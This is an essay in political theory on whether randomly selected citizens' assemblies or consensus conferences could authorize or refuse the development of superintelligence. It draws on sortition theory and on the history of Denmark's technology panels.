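# Citizens' Assemblies and Consensus Conferences as Bodies That Could Authorize Superintelligence

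## What would it mean for randomly chosen citizens to authorize superintelligence?

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay until most scientists agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The letter's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, has collected at least 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

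The condition about science at least indicates whose opinion counts, but the letter has no rule on who would measure public buy-in, how strong it would have to be, or whether the public is that of one country or of the world. A government that wanted to lift the ban could point to a favorable poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum, and its opponents could deny that this was what they had agreed to. Another possibility is a body of ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, debate it, and then grant or withhold permission on behalf of everyone else.

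The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, reported in its newsletter that early critics, including the policy analyst Dean Ball, objected to the lack of specifics on how to implement a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the specifics. That is a reasonable defence of asking for a ban, since people can agree to stop something before they agree on how to restart it, but it doesn't explain how the ban would be lifted. At least one prominent signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, seems to attach little weight to the public's part. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release for the launch (its website now dates it to March 2026), quoted Russell calling the initiative "simply a proposal to require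 adequate safety measures", which covers the condition about science but omits the one about buy-in.

The question has become pressing in late 2026 because people who build AI have begun to ask for limits. In September, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay with Audrey Tang, notes that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown, and proposes a citizens' assembly for all of humanity. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* cautions that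 superintelligence remains hypothetical, that experts have agreed on no threshold for its arrival, and that Wang's warning is one executive's assessment.

Several of these people leave the decision to the public. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, describes how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as a question "that society must answer". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote in a post the same day that society "will have to decide" this soon. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) printed the post in full. Neither OpenAI's text nor Altman's post includes a method for making the decision.

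They also assume an answer to the question of whether to build the technology at all. Altman asks how much smarter than people AI should become. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the question was "not just" whether to build AI but also how. The Obsolete newsletter post *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replied to his talk of democratic governance that a legitimate process would have to start with whether to build it. The post asked him whether any public would allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors, if a citizens' assembly or a referendum decided. It clearly implies that none would. That is a guess about how deliberation would turn out, and it would be odd to convene an assembly if its answer were already certain.

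### Bodies chosen by lot

Sortition is the practice of choosing the members of a public body by lot, as many countries do with jurors. A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen wholly or partly by lot, that deliberates on a public question. Organizers often use stratified selection, which means drawing lots so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. Members serve as citizens rather than as experts or party delegates. They receive evidence, question specialists and talk to one another before they reach a view.

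Mini-publics take three main forms. A consensus conference is a small panel of lay people who question experts in public and write a joint report; Denmark developed it for technology policy. A citizens' assembly is larger and runs longer, and its members vote on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of people before and after they deliberate, then report how individual opinions changed.

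| Form | Typical size | Typical length | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | About 15 people | Preparatory weekends, then a public conference of a few days | Panel learns the subject, settles its questions, hears experts in public, drafts its conclusions | A joint report |
| Citizens' assembly | Roughly 50 to 200 people | Weeks or months, often in weekend sessions | Members hear evidence, deliberate in small groups, draft proposals | Votes on recommendations |
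| Deliberative poll | Usually a few hundred people | Often a single weekend | Members answer a questionnaire, read briefing material, discuss it in groups, question experts, answer the questionnaire again | Shifts in individual opinion |

Whether a body produces a poll result, a vote or a joint report matters more for authorization than for ordinary policy advice. If support for building superintelligence rose from 35% to 52% over the weekend of a deliberative poll, the organizers would learn something about considered judgment, the opinion people hold after hearing balanced evidence and discussing it. But the participants would not have decided anything together, and someone else would have to rule on whether 52% was enough. An assembly vote produces a decision if someone set the required majority beforehand. A joint report can include reasons, doubts and conditions, which suits such an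 uncertain subject. It can also hide disagreement, because fifteen people who have to agree on a text may settle on wording that a government could read as approval and a campaigner could read as rejection.

### Advice, support, consent and authorization

"Buy-in" can refer to at least four different things, and people who write about AI and democracy often run them together.

Mini-publics normally give advice, which the recipient is free to reject. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, convened about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to the written principles that guide the company's AI model Claude. Obsolete objects that companies alone decide whether and how to use such suggestions. That is a criticism of the exercise if its organizers presented it as public control, but all advice leaves the decision to its recipient.

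Support is a favourable attitude that a person can hold without doing anything and that a pollster can find by asking. It comes in degrees and may be gone by the next month. A rise in support from 40% to 60% does not change anyone's rights.

Consent is an act by which a person gives up a claim against something being done to them. A patient who consents to an operation, for example, permits what would otherwise be an assault. This is different from supporting the operation, since a patient may think it is a good idea without having agreed to it, or may agree with great reluctance. Consent, unlike support, also requires that the person roughly understand what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse. And people can ordinarily consent only for themselves, or for someone who has given them the right to do so, which is a difficulty for a hundred strangers who propose to consent for a nation.

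To authorize something is to permit what would otherwise be forbidden, under a rule that gives somebody the power to do so. For example, the owner of a plot needs the planning office's approval to build a house even if all the neighbours are content, and with that approval may build over their protests. So a body can have the legal power to authorize something without the consent of those affected, and their consent alone does not give it that power.

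A mini-public could legally authorize superintelligence only if a prohibition were in force and a law or treaty allowed the body's verdict to lift it. Without a prohibition, a yes vote would only endorse something companies were already free to do. The most prominent American proposal includes a ban but no way for a mini-public to lift it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Less capable but still advanced systems could proceed with federal approval once a new department had written safety rules. Common Dreams reported in November that Sanders was still urging Congress to enact the ban.

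A legislature could write the missing rule by banning superintelligence and providing that an assembly of 150 people drawn by lot may lift the ban. The assembly would then have legal authority. Legitimacy would be harder to establish, because it requires that people who lost the argument, or never heard it, have good reason to accept the result. Whether they do depends partly on whether the members' agreement can count as anyone else's consent.

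The institute's own use of polling shows how easily the acts are confused. At the launch it released a survey of Americans. Hardin reported that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that no developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK", and said the institute had asked and people found it unacceptable. But the survey measured support in one country, among people who had not heard evidence or discussed it together. The 64% figure also concerns the Statement's scientific condition, not how respondents would want the public's agreement to be established. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence.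 He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100. If so, his figure includes everyone who preferred some other course, even people who may be happy to see superintelligence built under regulation.

### The verdicts a body could return

A body with real power to authorize superintelligence could permit it, refuse it, permit it on conditions, or postpone. Its members would first need to know what they were ruling on. The press release has a slightly weaker definition of superintelligence than the letter it announces, with "most cognitive tasks" instead of essentially all. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, sets a much lower bar. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A body could sensibly permit a system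 that matches people at many things and refuse one that outdoes all of them at nearly everything, so the same panel might reach opposite verdicts under the bill summary's definition and the letter's.

A decision to refuse superintelligence looks the same at first as a decision to postpone it, but only the postponement is meant to be reconsidered when more is known. Someone who refuses thinks superintelligence should not exist, whatever engineers learn about controlling it. The Sanders–Casar bill is a refusal, and the Statement is a postponement with two conditions. Both views have a following. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. A yes-or-no ballot would group those people with the ones who want to wait for better safety research, and a later government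 could not tell from the result whether a breakthrough in safety would satisfy the majority.

The effect of postponing a decision depends on the law in the meantime. If development is banned, a panel that asks for two more years stops it for two years. If development is lawful, companies can continue during that time unless the panel can impose a halt while it waits.

Permission on conditions differs from postponement in who makes the final decision. A postponed decision returns to the panel or to a successor, whereas under conditional permission development may start as soon as someone certifies that the conditions hold, and citizens need never consider it again. OpenAI proposes conditions of this kind. It wants developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language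 model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. It wants the test for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI concedes that interpreting such standards will take judgment, so a citizens' body that adopted them would give part of its power to whoever interpreted them, and would want to specify who that was.

Permitting and refusing may need different justifications. If a panel declines to lift a ban on superintelligence, people outside the panel keep the protection they had, but if it lifts the ban, it exposes them to a danger they never accepted. That danger may be large. Common Dreams cites an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, that AI has a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity. A later panel can reverse a refusal, but nobody may be left to reverse a permission that went badly wrong. This is a strong reason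 to require more for permission than for refusal, such as a larger majority.

That argument is not conclusive, because delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. If superintelligence would bring such cures sooner, some people would die because of a refusal, and they would have had no more say in the decision than the people whom permission would put at risk. Where the law does not already ban superintelligence, a refusal also takes away an existing freedom, so those who want to impose it owe developers a justification, though a serious risk to third parties is the usual ground for such limits.

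If a national panel authorized superintelligence, it could expose the whole world to the resulting system. The panel would have to explain why its members could accept that risk for foreigners, who had no chance of being drawn in the lottery. A refusal would protect nobody if developers elsewhere continued, so a panel that refused would need some reason to think its decision would have an effect abroad. Opponents of a slowdown make this point when they warn that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. Their critics answer that this reasoning encourages a contest like the nuclear arms race.

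## Can a random sample of citizens consent on behalf of everyone?

Suppose a country of 100 million adults has banned superintelligence, but its law lets an assembly of 100 randomly chosen citizens lift the ban by majority vote. After hearing evidence for several months, the assembly votes 70 to 30 to permit development. Ruth, who was not selected, objects because she believes superintelligence could kill her. The assembly had the legal power to lift the ban, but Ruth never agreed to the risk. Political theorists disagree about whether the votes of 70 strangers can stand in for her consent or give her some other reason to accept the result.

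### What the public would think

James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, argues that a random sample of citizens can show what the whole public would think if everyone heard balanced evidence and discussed it. He reasons that because the sample is random, its opinions match the public's at the start, so the public's opinions would change in the same way after the same experience. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) quotes his claim that deliberative polling "has a strong basis for representing the considered judgments of the people". Lafont is a prominent critic of giving mini-publics the power to decide, but she grants for the sake of argument that a well-drawn sample mirrors the public before it deliberates.

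If Fishkin is right, the 70–30 vote is good evidence that most of the country would permit superintelligence on reflection, but it could still be a poor forecast of what Ruth would decide. Suppose the assembly began evenly split and nobody who started in favour changed their mind. Then 20 of the 50 initial opponents switched sides and 30 did not. Ruth starts as an opponent, so the best estimate from the sample is a 60% chance that she would still have objected after hearing everything.

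Lafont also objects that deliberation undoes the resemblance that made the sample representative. Organizers hold these events because they expect members to change their views, and the more those views change, the less they resemble the public's. If most of the public still opposes superintelligence when the assembly votes yes, the assembly can't claim to speak for the public. Lafont says that its members could become "the ultimate usurpers", because they look so much like the people they claim to speak for.

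Defenders could stop claiming that such an assembly resembles the public and say only that it makes better decisions. Lafont replies that they would then have no reason to insist on a representative sample of citizens. A panel chosen only to make good decisions might do better if it included more experts or some foreigners, or excluded people who are likely to be biased, as courts try to do with juries. And if uninformed opinion deserves so little weight, it is hard to explain why people who hold it should vote in elections.

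This is a good argument against anyone who claims that a mini-public is both the best judge and the true voice of the people. It is weaker against someone who thinks a mini-public does fairly well in both roles and that no other institution does. But a sensible compromise between competence and representativeness isn't Ruth's consent, and Fishkin doesn't say it is. In *The Voice of the People* he distinguishes a sample that speaks for the nation from "the entire citizenry actually speaking for itself". Lafont (2020) says in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to her critics, that Fishkin regards mini-publics with a direct link to government as a second-best strategy for societies in which most people will never deliberate seriously.

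### An equal chance to decide

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, thinks that people who worry about Ruth's consent overrate what elections give her. In *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy* (2017), she argues that citizens of ancient Athens could hold office, whereas modern representative government left most people able only to consent to being ruled by others. Elections do not ensure that citizens take an effective part in decisions, control the agenda or understand the issues. In her book *Open Democracy*, she proposes giving a central role to assemblies chosen by lot, in which everyone has an equal chance to serve.

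In Ruth's country that chance was one in a million. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, another defender of selection by lot, proposes 20 single-issue legislatures, each with 450 randomly selected members. *Lottocracy*, Greene's (2026) review of Guerrero's book of the same name, reports that people would have roughly a 12% chance of serving at some point in their lives. Guerrero considers this more meaningful than the tiny chance that one person's vote decides an election. A single assembly on superintelligence can't offer people anything close to a 12% chance of serving. The draw would still be fair, as drawing straws is, but people who draw straws have usually agreed to be bound by the result.

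In her 1967 theory of representation, Hanna Pitkin described representing people as making them present when they are absent. She distinguished two formal accounts of how someone becomes a representative, either by being authorized beforehand by the people represented or by having to answer to them afterwards. Ruth did not choose the 70 members who voted yes and can't remove them, so neither account applies. The members resemble the population, but a group can be typical of a nation without having authority to act for it.

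According to *Landemore* (2021), a critical post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, Landemore holds that a body drawn by lot has proper authority if a majority of voters approved the lottery itself in a referendum open to everyone. If Ruth's country had held such a referendum, she could have voted on the procedure, though not on its result. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge takes a similar view. In Lafont's account, Mansbridge assumes that people do not defer blindly to an institution if they authorize it and keep the right to withdraw its authority. Lafont replies that citizens who put a dictator in charge would not be living in a democracy merely because they could dismiss him later.

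The comparison with a dictator is unfair to most assemblies, which answer one question and then dissolve. It is partly fair to an assembly that authorizes superintelligence, because the right to withdraw its authority may be useless after it has permitted something irreversible.

Under Landemore's own model, the assembly would probably not make the final decision. In a symposium on *Open Democracy*, which Mansbridge introduced, the philosopher Joshua Cohen describes the model as a randomly selected body that is open to citizens' initiatives and online contributions, and connected to a referendum of the whole people on central issues. Permission to build superintelligence is surely a central issue, so Landemore could tell Ruth that the 70–30 vote should lead to a national ballot, in which she could vote no.

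Another contributor to the symposium, the political theorist Daniela Cammack, explains why an open vote matters. The Athenians described councils and courts drawn by lot as acting "on behalf of" the whole community, which is a precedent for Landemore's view. But they also held open mass meetings, which about a fifth of the citizens typically attended. Cammack argues that we can infer that absent people were content to let others decide only if everyone who wished to take part could have. Someone who stays home on election day has arguably left the choice to her neighbours, but we cannot infer Ruth's consent from her absence, because she could not have walked into the citizens' assembly and voted.

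Nadia Urbinati, who criticized government by lot in *The Lottocratic Mentality*, written with Lafont, defends elected representation as a relationship that continues over time. As Landemore describes Urbinati's theory, citizens judge and criticize their representatives, who have a duty to take up their claims, and the exchange leads to better decisions than either side would have made alone. Once Ruth's assembly has voted and disbanded, she has nobody to petition or vote out. Landemore objects that people in Urbinati's system can criticize freely but still have no direct access to the decision. That is a fair criticism of ordinary politics, but Ruth has no access to the assembly's decision either.

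### Whether lot protects against capture

Guerrero's main argument compares the assembly with the alternatives. Ruth may distrust 70 strangers, but if they didn't decide, politicians probably would. *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (Guerrero, 2021) calls an official captured if she uses her position to advance the interests of the powerful where they conflict with good or responsive policy. Elections are supposed to prevent this by letting voters remove her, but voters can do so intelligently only if they know what she did, understand the issue, and can tell whether her decision was good for them or for society. Where voters lack that knowledge, elections provide no meaningful accountability, and Guerrero expects wealthy interests to take advantage.

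Superintelligence fits this description well. Few voters could judge whether a legislator was right to accept a company's safety tests, and the companies seeking permission have a lot of money and a strong interest in the outcome. Assembly members drawn by lot don't have to fund campaigns or seek re-election.

Randomly selected citizens could still be tempted by a well-paid job afterwards. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, another review of Guerrero's book, notes that he proposes safeguards against this, but that they might also work for elected politicians. Guerrero's case would then rest on the kinds of capture that elections cause. Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, thinks random selection can help control elites, but that most proposals give the selected citizens legislative tasks that are too open-ended. He prefers to use them for popular oversight. Voting on whether a developer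 has met fixed criteria would be close to oversight, but an assembly that had to invent the criteria would depend far more on its advisers.

Greene objects that Guerrero undervalues political competition. People sometimes vote to register discontent, and a protest vote can change a party's platform. Ruth and others who share her view could organize to win a parliamentary election, but they can't organize to win a lottery. Greene worries that without such an outlet, mass movements could threaten society's stability. Guerrero could reply that losers accept results largely because they think the procedure was fair, and that a lottery can be as fair as an election. The absence of corruption would remove only one reason for Ruth to reject the verdict, though, and wouldn't mean that she had agreed to it.

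### Blind deference

Lafont's central charge in *Democracy without Shortcuts* is that powerful mini-publics require everyone else to defer to them blindly. Deference is blind, in her sense, when people have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information and time to think. Even someone who knows nothing about reproductive health can follow Planned Parenthood without deferring blindly if she shares its values, but then she can't sensibly follow the Pro-Life Action League too. A representative assembly contains people with both sets of values, and outsiders can't tell before the vote which side will win.

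Ruth could read the transcripts and decide whether the majority reasoned as she would have. Lafont replies that she would then be trusting her own judgment, and that if she still disagreed, she would know the majority did not represent her.

On Lafont's view, it isn't enough for Ruth to believe that the assembly is likely to be right. Lafont's example is editing the genes of human embryos. Someone who learns only that a majority favours it doesn't know whether they think the procedure is harmless or think its benefits justify the danger, and each reason would commit her to different conclusions on other questions. Ruth is in the same position. The 70 may have thought the risk was tiny, or accepted a large one for the sake of medical cures, or expected a rival country to go ahead regardless. Unless she knows which, she can obey their decision but can't make it her own.

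The political theorist Robert Goodin challenges this with a proof by Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person their way more often than any other rule. Lafont accepts that someone who defers to majorities for that reason isn't deferring blindly. She seems to concede more than she intends. She says elsewhere that outsiders have no more reason to identify with a mini-public's majority than with its minority. But if a citizen with no leaning learns that 70 of 100 randomly chosen people favoured permission after hearing the evidence, she has some reason to think she would probably have joined them. Lafont's charge is much stronger for Ruth, who already knows which side she is on.

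Other replies would change the institution. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests pairing an allotted chamber with an elected one, so that the public could examine a bill before it became law. *How Dysfunctional Must Real-World Democracies Become Before* argues that a gradual move to a mixture of lot and elections would largely neutralize blind deference and the danger that citizens become alienated from laws they had no part in. These arrangements would give Ruth a representative to lobby and perhaps vote out, but the assembly would no longer authorize superintelligence by itself.

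Goodin points out that Lafont also expects people to live under decisions they reject. Lafont agrees that no procedure can satisfy everyone, but argues that losers should at least receive reasons they can use to reopen the argument, as they do when a constitutional court rules against them. She accepts some uses of mini-publics. A minority could cite a favourable verdict to show that informed citizens had come to share its view, or an assembly could publish the main arguments before a referendum. In both cases the rest of the public still has to be persuaded.

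Lafont thinks governments that skip this work will regret it. The philosopher Philip Pettit has proposed a commission, partly representative of the public, to oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians can't exploit public anger after a terrible crime. Lafont answers that if the public never settles its view, it remains open to manipulation, and a backlash can follow. An assembly that permitted superintelligence against majority opinion would leave the government with the same problem.

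### Trusting an assembly without letting it decide

Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed a middle position in 2012. People don't have time to study every question they may have to vote on. Where they have no opinion of their own, they could use a mini-public's recommendation as a guide, much as they might follow an organization they trust, and then cast their own votes. *Can deliberative minipublics address the cognitive challenges of democratic citizenship?* defends this reasoning on the grounds that even attentive citizens can't engage knowledgeably with most decisions that affect them. Democracies therefore need a division of labour in which people rely on others' judgment, but they often lack institutions that help people decide whom to trust.

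On this view, the 70–30 vote would inform a referendum or a decision by parliament. People with no opinion could follow it. Ruth, who has an opinion, could read the assembly's arguments and still vote no, and nobody would claim she had consented through the assembly.

Lafont thinks even this goes too far. She imagines a proposal that would have won 65% of the vote but gets 80% because uninterested citizens copied a mini-public's recommendation. The government could then present the result as overwhelming support, which would disadvantage those still fighting the proposal. That would be a serious distortion if lifting a ban depended on "strong public buy-in". André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg suggest a more careful form of reliance, in which people look further into the arguments if a recommendation contradicts their own opinion or passed with a narrow majority such as 52%. Lafont finds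 this plausible, because people who check the arguments are making up their own minds.

Ballangé (2025) argues in *The Trust-Building Use of Minipublics in Times of Democratic Crisis* that mini-publics depend on citizens' confidence in the wider system that authorizes and responds to them, so they can't easily repair that confidence where it is missing. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger found in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* that citizens of the United States, Ireland and Finland were very reluctant to give mini-publics power, so many people may prefer to keep them in an advisory role.

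### Hypothetical consent and a risk of death

Even if the assembly could show that Ruth herself would have voted yes after months of hearings, which it can't, she still wouldn't have agreed. What a person would have agreed to matters most when nobody can ask her. Greene describes a thought experiment of Guerrero's in which the few people unhurt in a plane crash suddenly become responsible for a larger group of stranded survivors. If one survivor is unconscious and needs an operation, the others can reasonably act on what she would probably want. If she is awake and refuses, they can explain the danger and ask her again, but they can't justify operating by saying that a better-informed version of her would have said yes. Ruth can also be asked, so a prediction of her vote can't replace her consent.

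A good outcome wouldn't supply the missing consent either. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) warns against mistaking an AI system's performance for authorization, since even a perfectly benevolent system could face a crisis of legitimacy. Abiri is concerned with whether people believe that power over them is rightful, not whether they consented to it, but good performance guarantees neither. If superintelligence one day cured Ruth of cancer, she might be glad that the assembly had ignored her, but she still wouldn't have consented.

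Governments rarely have everyone's consent, and majority rule is the usual substitute. Majority rule is easiest to defend when people make many decisions together. The Rae–Taylor proof is about how often people get their way, which is some comfort to those who lose one vote if they can expect to win others, but there would be no later votes if superintelligence killed everyone. Lafont also holds that in a constitutional democracy a majority can't legitimately settle questions of fundamental rights just by outvoting the minority. She isn't writing about superintelligence, but the right not to be killed is among the most fundamental rights.

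A defender of the assembly could answer that majorities impose risks of death all the time. Parliaments set speed limits and license power stations knowing that some people will die as a result. If each person could veto every such risk, nobody could build a road, so individual consent can't be a general condition for imposing risk.

But most risks we accept on this basis are small for any one person, and a later government can lower the speed limit or close the power station. At the bottom of Hinton's range of 10–20%, Ruth's chance of being killed would be one in ten. Someone who believed the real figure was one in a million could reasonably compare superintelligence to a road. Whether a majority may impose the risk therefore depends partly on the size of the risk, which experts dispute and the assembly would have to estimate. Its members would owe Ruth an explanation of why they thought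 the danger was small enough, beyond the fact that most of them had voted to accept it.

### If the assembly refuses

Now suppose the assembly votes 70 to 30 to keep the ban. Ruth is relieved, but Daniel, who has an incurable disease and hoped that superintelligence would find a treatment, objects. Much of the theory applies to him unchanged. Fishkin's evidence about considered judgment supports a refusal as strongly as a permission. Landemore's referendum on the lottery would give the assembly the same authority over Daniel as over Ruth, and he can no more choose or remove its members than she could. MacKenzie and Warren would let him treat the vote as advice and campaign against it.

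Guerrero's argument gives some reason to treat a yes vote differently from a no vote. The companies that stand to profit from superintelligence would lobby for permission, so a yes vote calls for a closer search for signs of capture. But firms that fear a stronger competitor, or a foreign government that wants to build superintelligence first, could also spend money to push for a no vote.

Lafont would say that Daniel is being asked to defer just as blindly as Ruth was. But she attaches great importance to the losers' ability to reopen the debate, and after a refusal Daniel and his allies can do that for as long as they live, which for Daniel may not be long. For the country as a whole, a refusal is easier to reconcile with her theory than a permission, which might leave nobody alive to reopen the debate.

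The larger difference between permitting superintelligence and refusing it is that only permission accepts a danger on other people's behalf, and the assembly needs some standing to do that. Similarly, a surgeon who can't establish that a patient has agreed to an operation should not operate, but he doesn't need her consent to leave her alone. Doubts about whether 100 people can consent for 100 million therefore count against a yes vote and leave a no vote largely unaffected.

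Refusal still does harm through delay. Someone who judges policies only by their expected results will give Daniel's death the same weight as a death caused by superintelligence, and will think it matters little who consented to what.

If the law had required 80 votes for permission, for example, the original vote of 70 to 30 would have left the ban in place. Supporters of development could complain that 30 people had overruled 70. That would be a strong objection in an ordinary policy dispute, but it is weaker when the 70 want to expose the 30 to a risk of death. However, a higher threshold only reduces the number of people who bear the risk against their will. If the sample is accurate, a vote of 70 to 30 means that about 30 million adults would still object after hearing the evidence, and a vote of 90 to 10 means that about 10 million would.

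## What did consensus conferences change in Denmark?

The Danish lay panels that judged new technologies from 1987 onwards wrote reports that Parliament could ignore. Unlike Ruth's assembly, they had no legal power to lift a ban. Admirers of the panels say Parliament often listened, and they can point to decisions that restricted the technology in question. It is harder to tell whether Parliament would have decided differently without the panels.

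### From medical panels to lay panels

Denmark's institutions for debating technology grew out of public controversy over biotechnology and computing in the 1980s, as Horst and Irwin (2010) explain in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*. In 1986 Parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology for a limited period, and in 1995 it replaced the Board with an independent public institution of the same name. EPTA, the network of European bodies that assess technology for parliaments, lists the founders' expectations in its *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. The Board was to spread knowledge about technology and its effects on people, give Parliament assessments and ideas for political action, and build on experiments in action research, in which social scientists work with the people they study.

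The Board took the consensus conference from American medicine. In 1976 the United States Congress became alarmed at the rising cost of health care, and the National Institutes of Health responded with conferences to assess new technologies such as magnetic resonance imaging and dental implants. *The issue of framing and consensus conferences* (Wallace, 2001) reports that only experts took part. They deliberated for three or four days, then published a detailed analysis that explained how they had resolved their differences.

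The Danes kept the joint report but had lay citizens write it instead of experts. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, says the Danes wanted to help policymakers understand the social setting of new technologies and to stimulate informed public debate. Lay citizens suited the different kind of question the Danes were asking. Doctors can find out whether an implant is safe, but their training doesn't tell them whether a country should breed animals to withstand factory farming. Permission to build superintelligence would depend both on whether engineers can control it and on whether people want it, and the Danish format is better suited to finding out what people want.

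### How a conference worked

The Board looked for subjects that worried the public and that Parliament would soon discuss. Sclove (2010) writes in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* that a suitable subject is broader than the toxicity of a single chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. The question of whether to permit superintelligence may be too broad by this standard, since the answer would affect work, war and medicine at once.

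For each conference, the Board appointed a steering committee, which might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group. The Board then advertised in newspapers for lay volunteers or sent invitations to a random sample of 2,000 people. Applicants had to write a one-page letter about their background and reasons for taking part. Between 100 and 200 people usually replied. The Board picked about 15 of them who roughly reflected the population and had no special knowledge of the subject or stake in it.

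Random selection therefore played a part only when the Board mailed invitations at random, and even then at least nine in ten of those invited didn't apply. Fishkin's argument that a random sample shows what the whole public would think doesn't apply to a panel of 15 volunteers. Sclove himself says the members were not a scientific sample.

The panel first met for a weekend with a neutral facilitator. Members discussed a background paper that the Board had commissioned and the steering committee had screened, and they began writing questions for experts. The Board used those questions to look for experts, including specialists in ethics and representatives of unions, industry and environmental groups. *Experts on public trial* (Blok 2007) adds that the citizens could select their preferred experts from the committee's suggestions. At a second weekend, the panel read more and refined its questions,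 and the invited experts then prepared short answers in plain language.

The conference itself lasted four days and was open to the press, politicians and the public. It usually took place in the Parliament building, though the Board held its 1995 conference on gene therapy in a Copenhagen theatre. On the first day, each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second day, the panel cross-examined the experts about gaps and disagreements, then dismissed them and began to write.

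Experts did not always convince the citizens who cross-examined them. Blok attended a 2003 conference on environmental economics, where economists defended methods such as cost–benefit analysis against critics from other fields. Blok thinks the economists failed to convince the citizens largely because they didn't reflect on the values built into their own work.

The panel wrote its report in private over the rest of the second day and the third, often working into the early hours, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*. The Board supplied secretaries and editors, but the citizens controlled the content. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a recent evaluation of the format, notes that they did not settle disputes by majority vote. The Board sought consensus because a divided parliament still has to adopt one policy, and the Board wanted to know whether a mixed group of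 citizens could agree on one. When the panel couldn't agree, it often said so in the report.

On the last morning, the experts could comment only to correct outright factual errors. This protected the panel's judgment, but it relied on everyone being able to tell a factual error from a judgment. If a panel on superintelligence wrote that the risk of catastrophe was small, some experts would call that a factual error and others would defend it.

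The citizens then presented their report, usually 15 to 30 pages, at a national press conference. The Board publicized it through leaflets, videos and local meetings. But Blok found that outsiders could not attend the panel's private discussions and that no record of them existed. Someone in Ruth's position could read the panel's conclusions and stated reasons, but could not learn how its members had persuaded each other.

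### What Parliament did

The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards excluded genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme. That decision withheld public money from such research but did not by itself make it illegal.

Parliament went further after the 1989 conference on food irradiation, the use of radiation to kill germs and insects in food. It banned the process for everything except dry spices. Sclove credits the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing both decisions and a law that limited employers' and insurers' use of genetic screening.

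In 1992, a later panel reached a more mixed verdict on transgenic animals, which carry genes that scientists have transferred into them. Its members feared that patents on animals would encourage people to treat animals, and eventually other people, as mere objects. They also warned that modified animals released into the wild might displace native species. But they saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping genetically engineered cows in fenced fields, and they supported freezing sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity. A yes-or-no vote on transgenic animals would not have recorded these distinctions.

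Companies sometimes responded to a panel's report without waiting for a law. In the early 1990s the Danish biotechnology company Novo Nordisk reviewed its research strategy after a panel deplored designing animals to suit industrial farming but endorsed genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. The company had a commercial reason to pay attention, since the report was an early indication of which products Danes might reject.

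The 1995 conference on gene therapy came closest to a question of authorization. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, the organizers asked the panel, among other things, whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all. But the citizens only advised, and the decision stayed with Parliament.

Recommendations that came to nothing are harder to trace. In 1989 another panel discussed the mapping of the human genome. It feared that parents might one day seek abortions because a foetus was colour-blind or left-handed, and 14 of its 15 members asked for a law against screening foetuses for such conditions in most circumstances. Sclove mentions the law on employers and insurers but no law against such screening. He was arguing for such conferences in the United States and would have had good reason to mention one, so Parliament probably didn't act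 on the panel's request.

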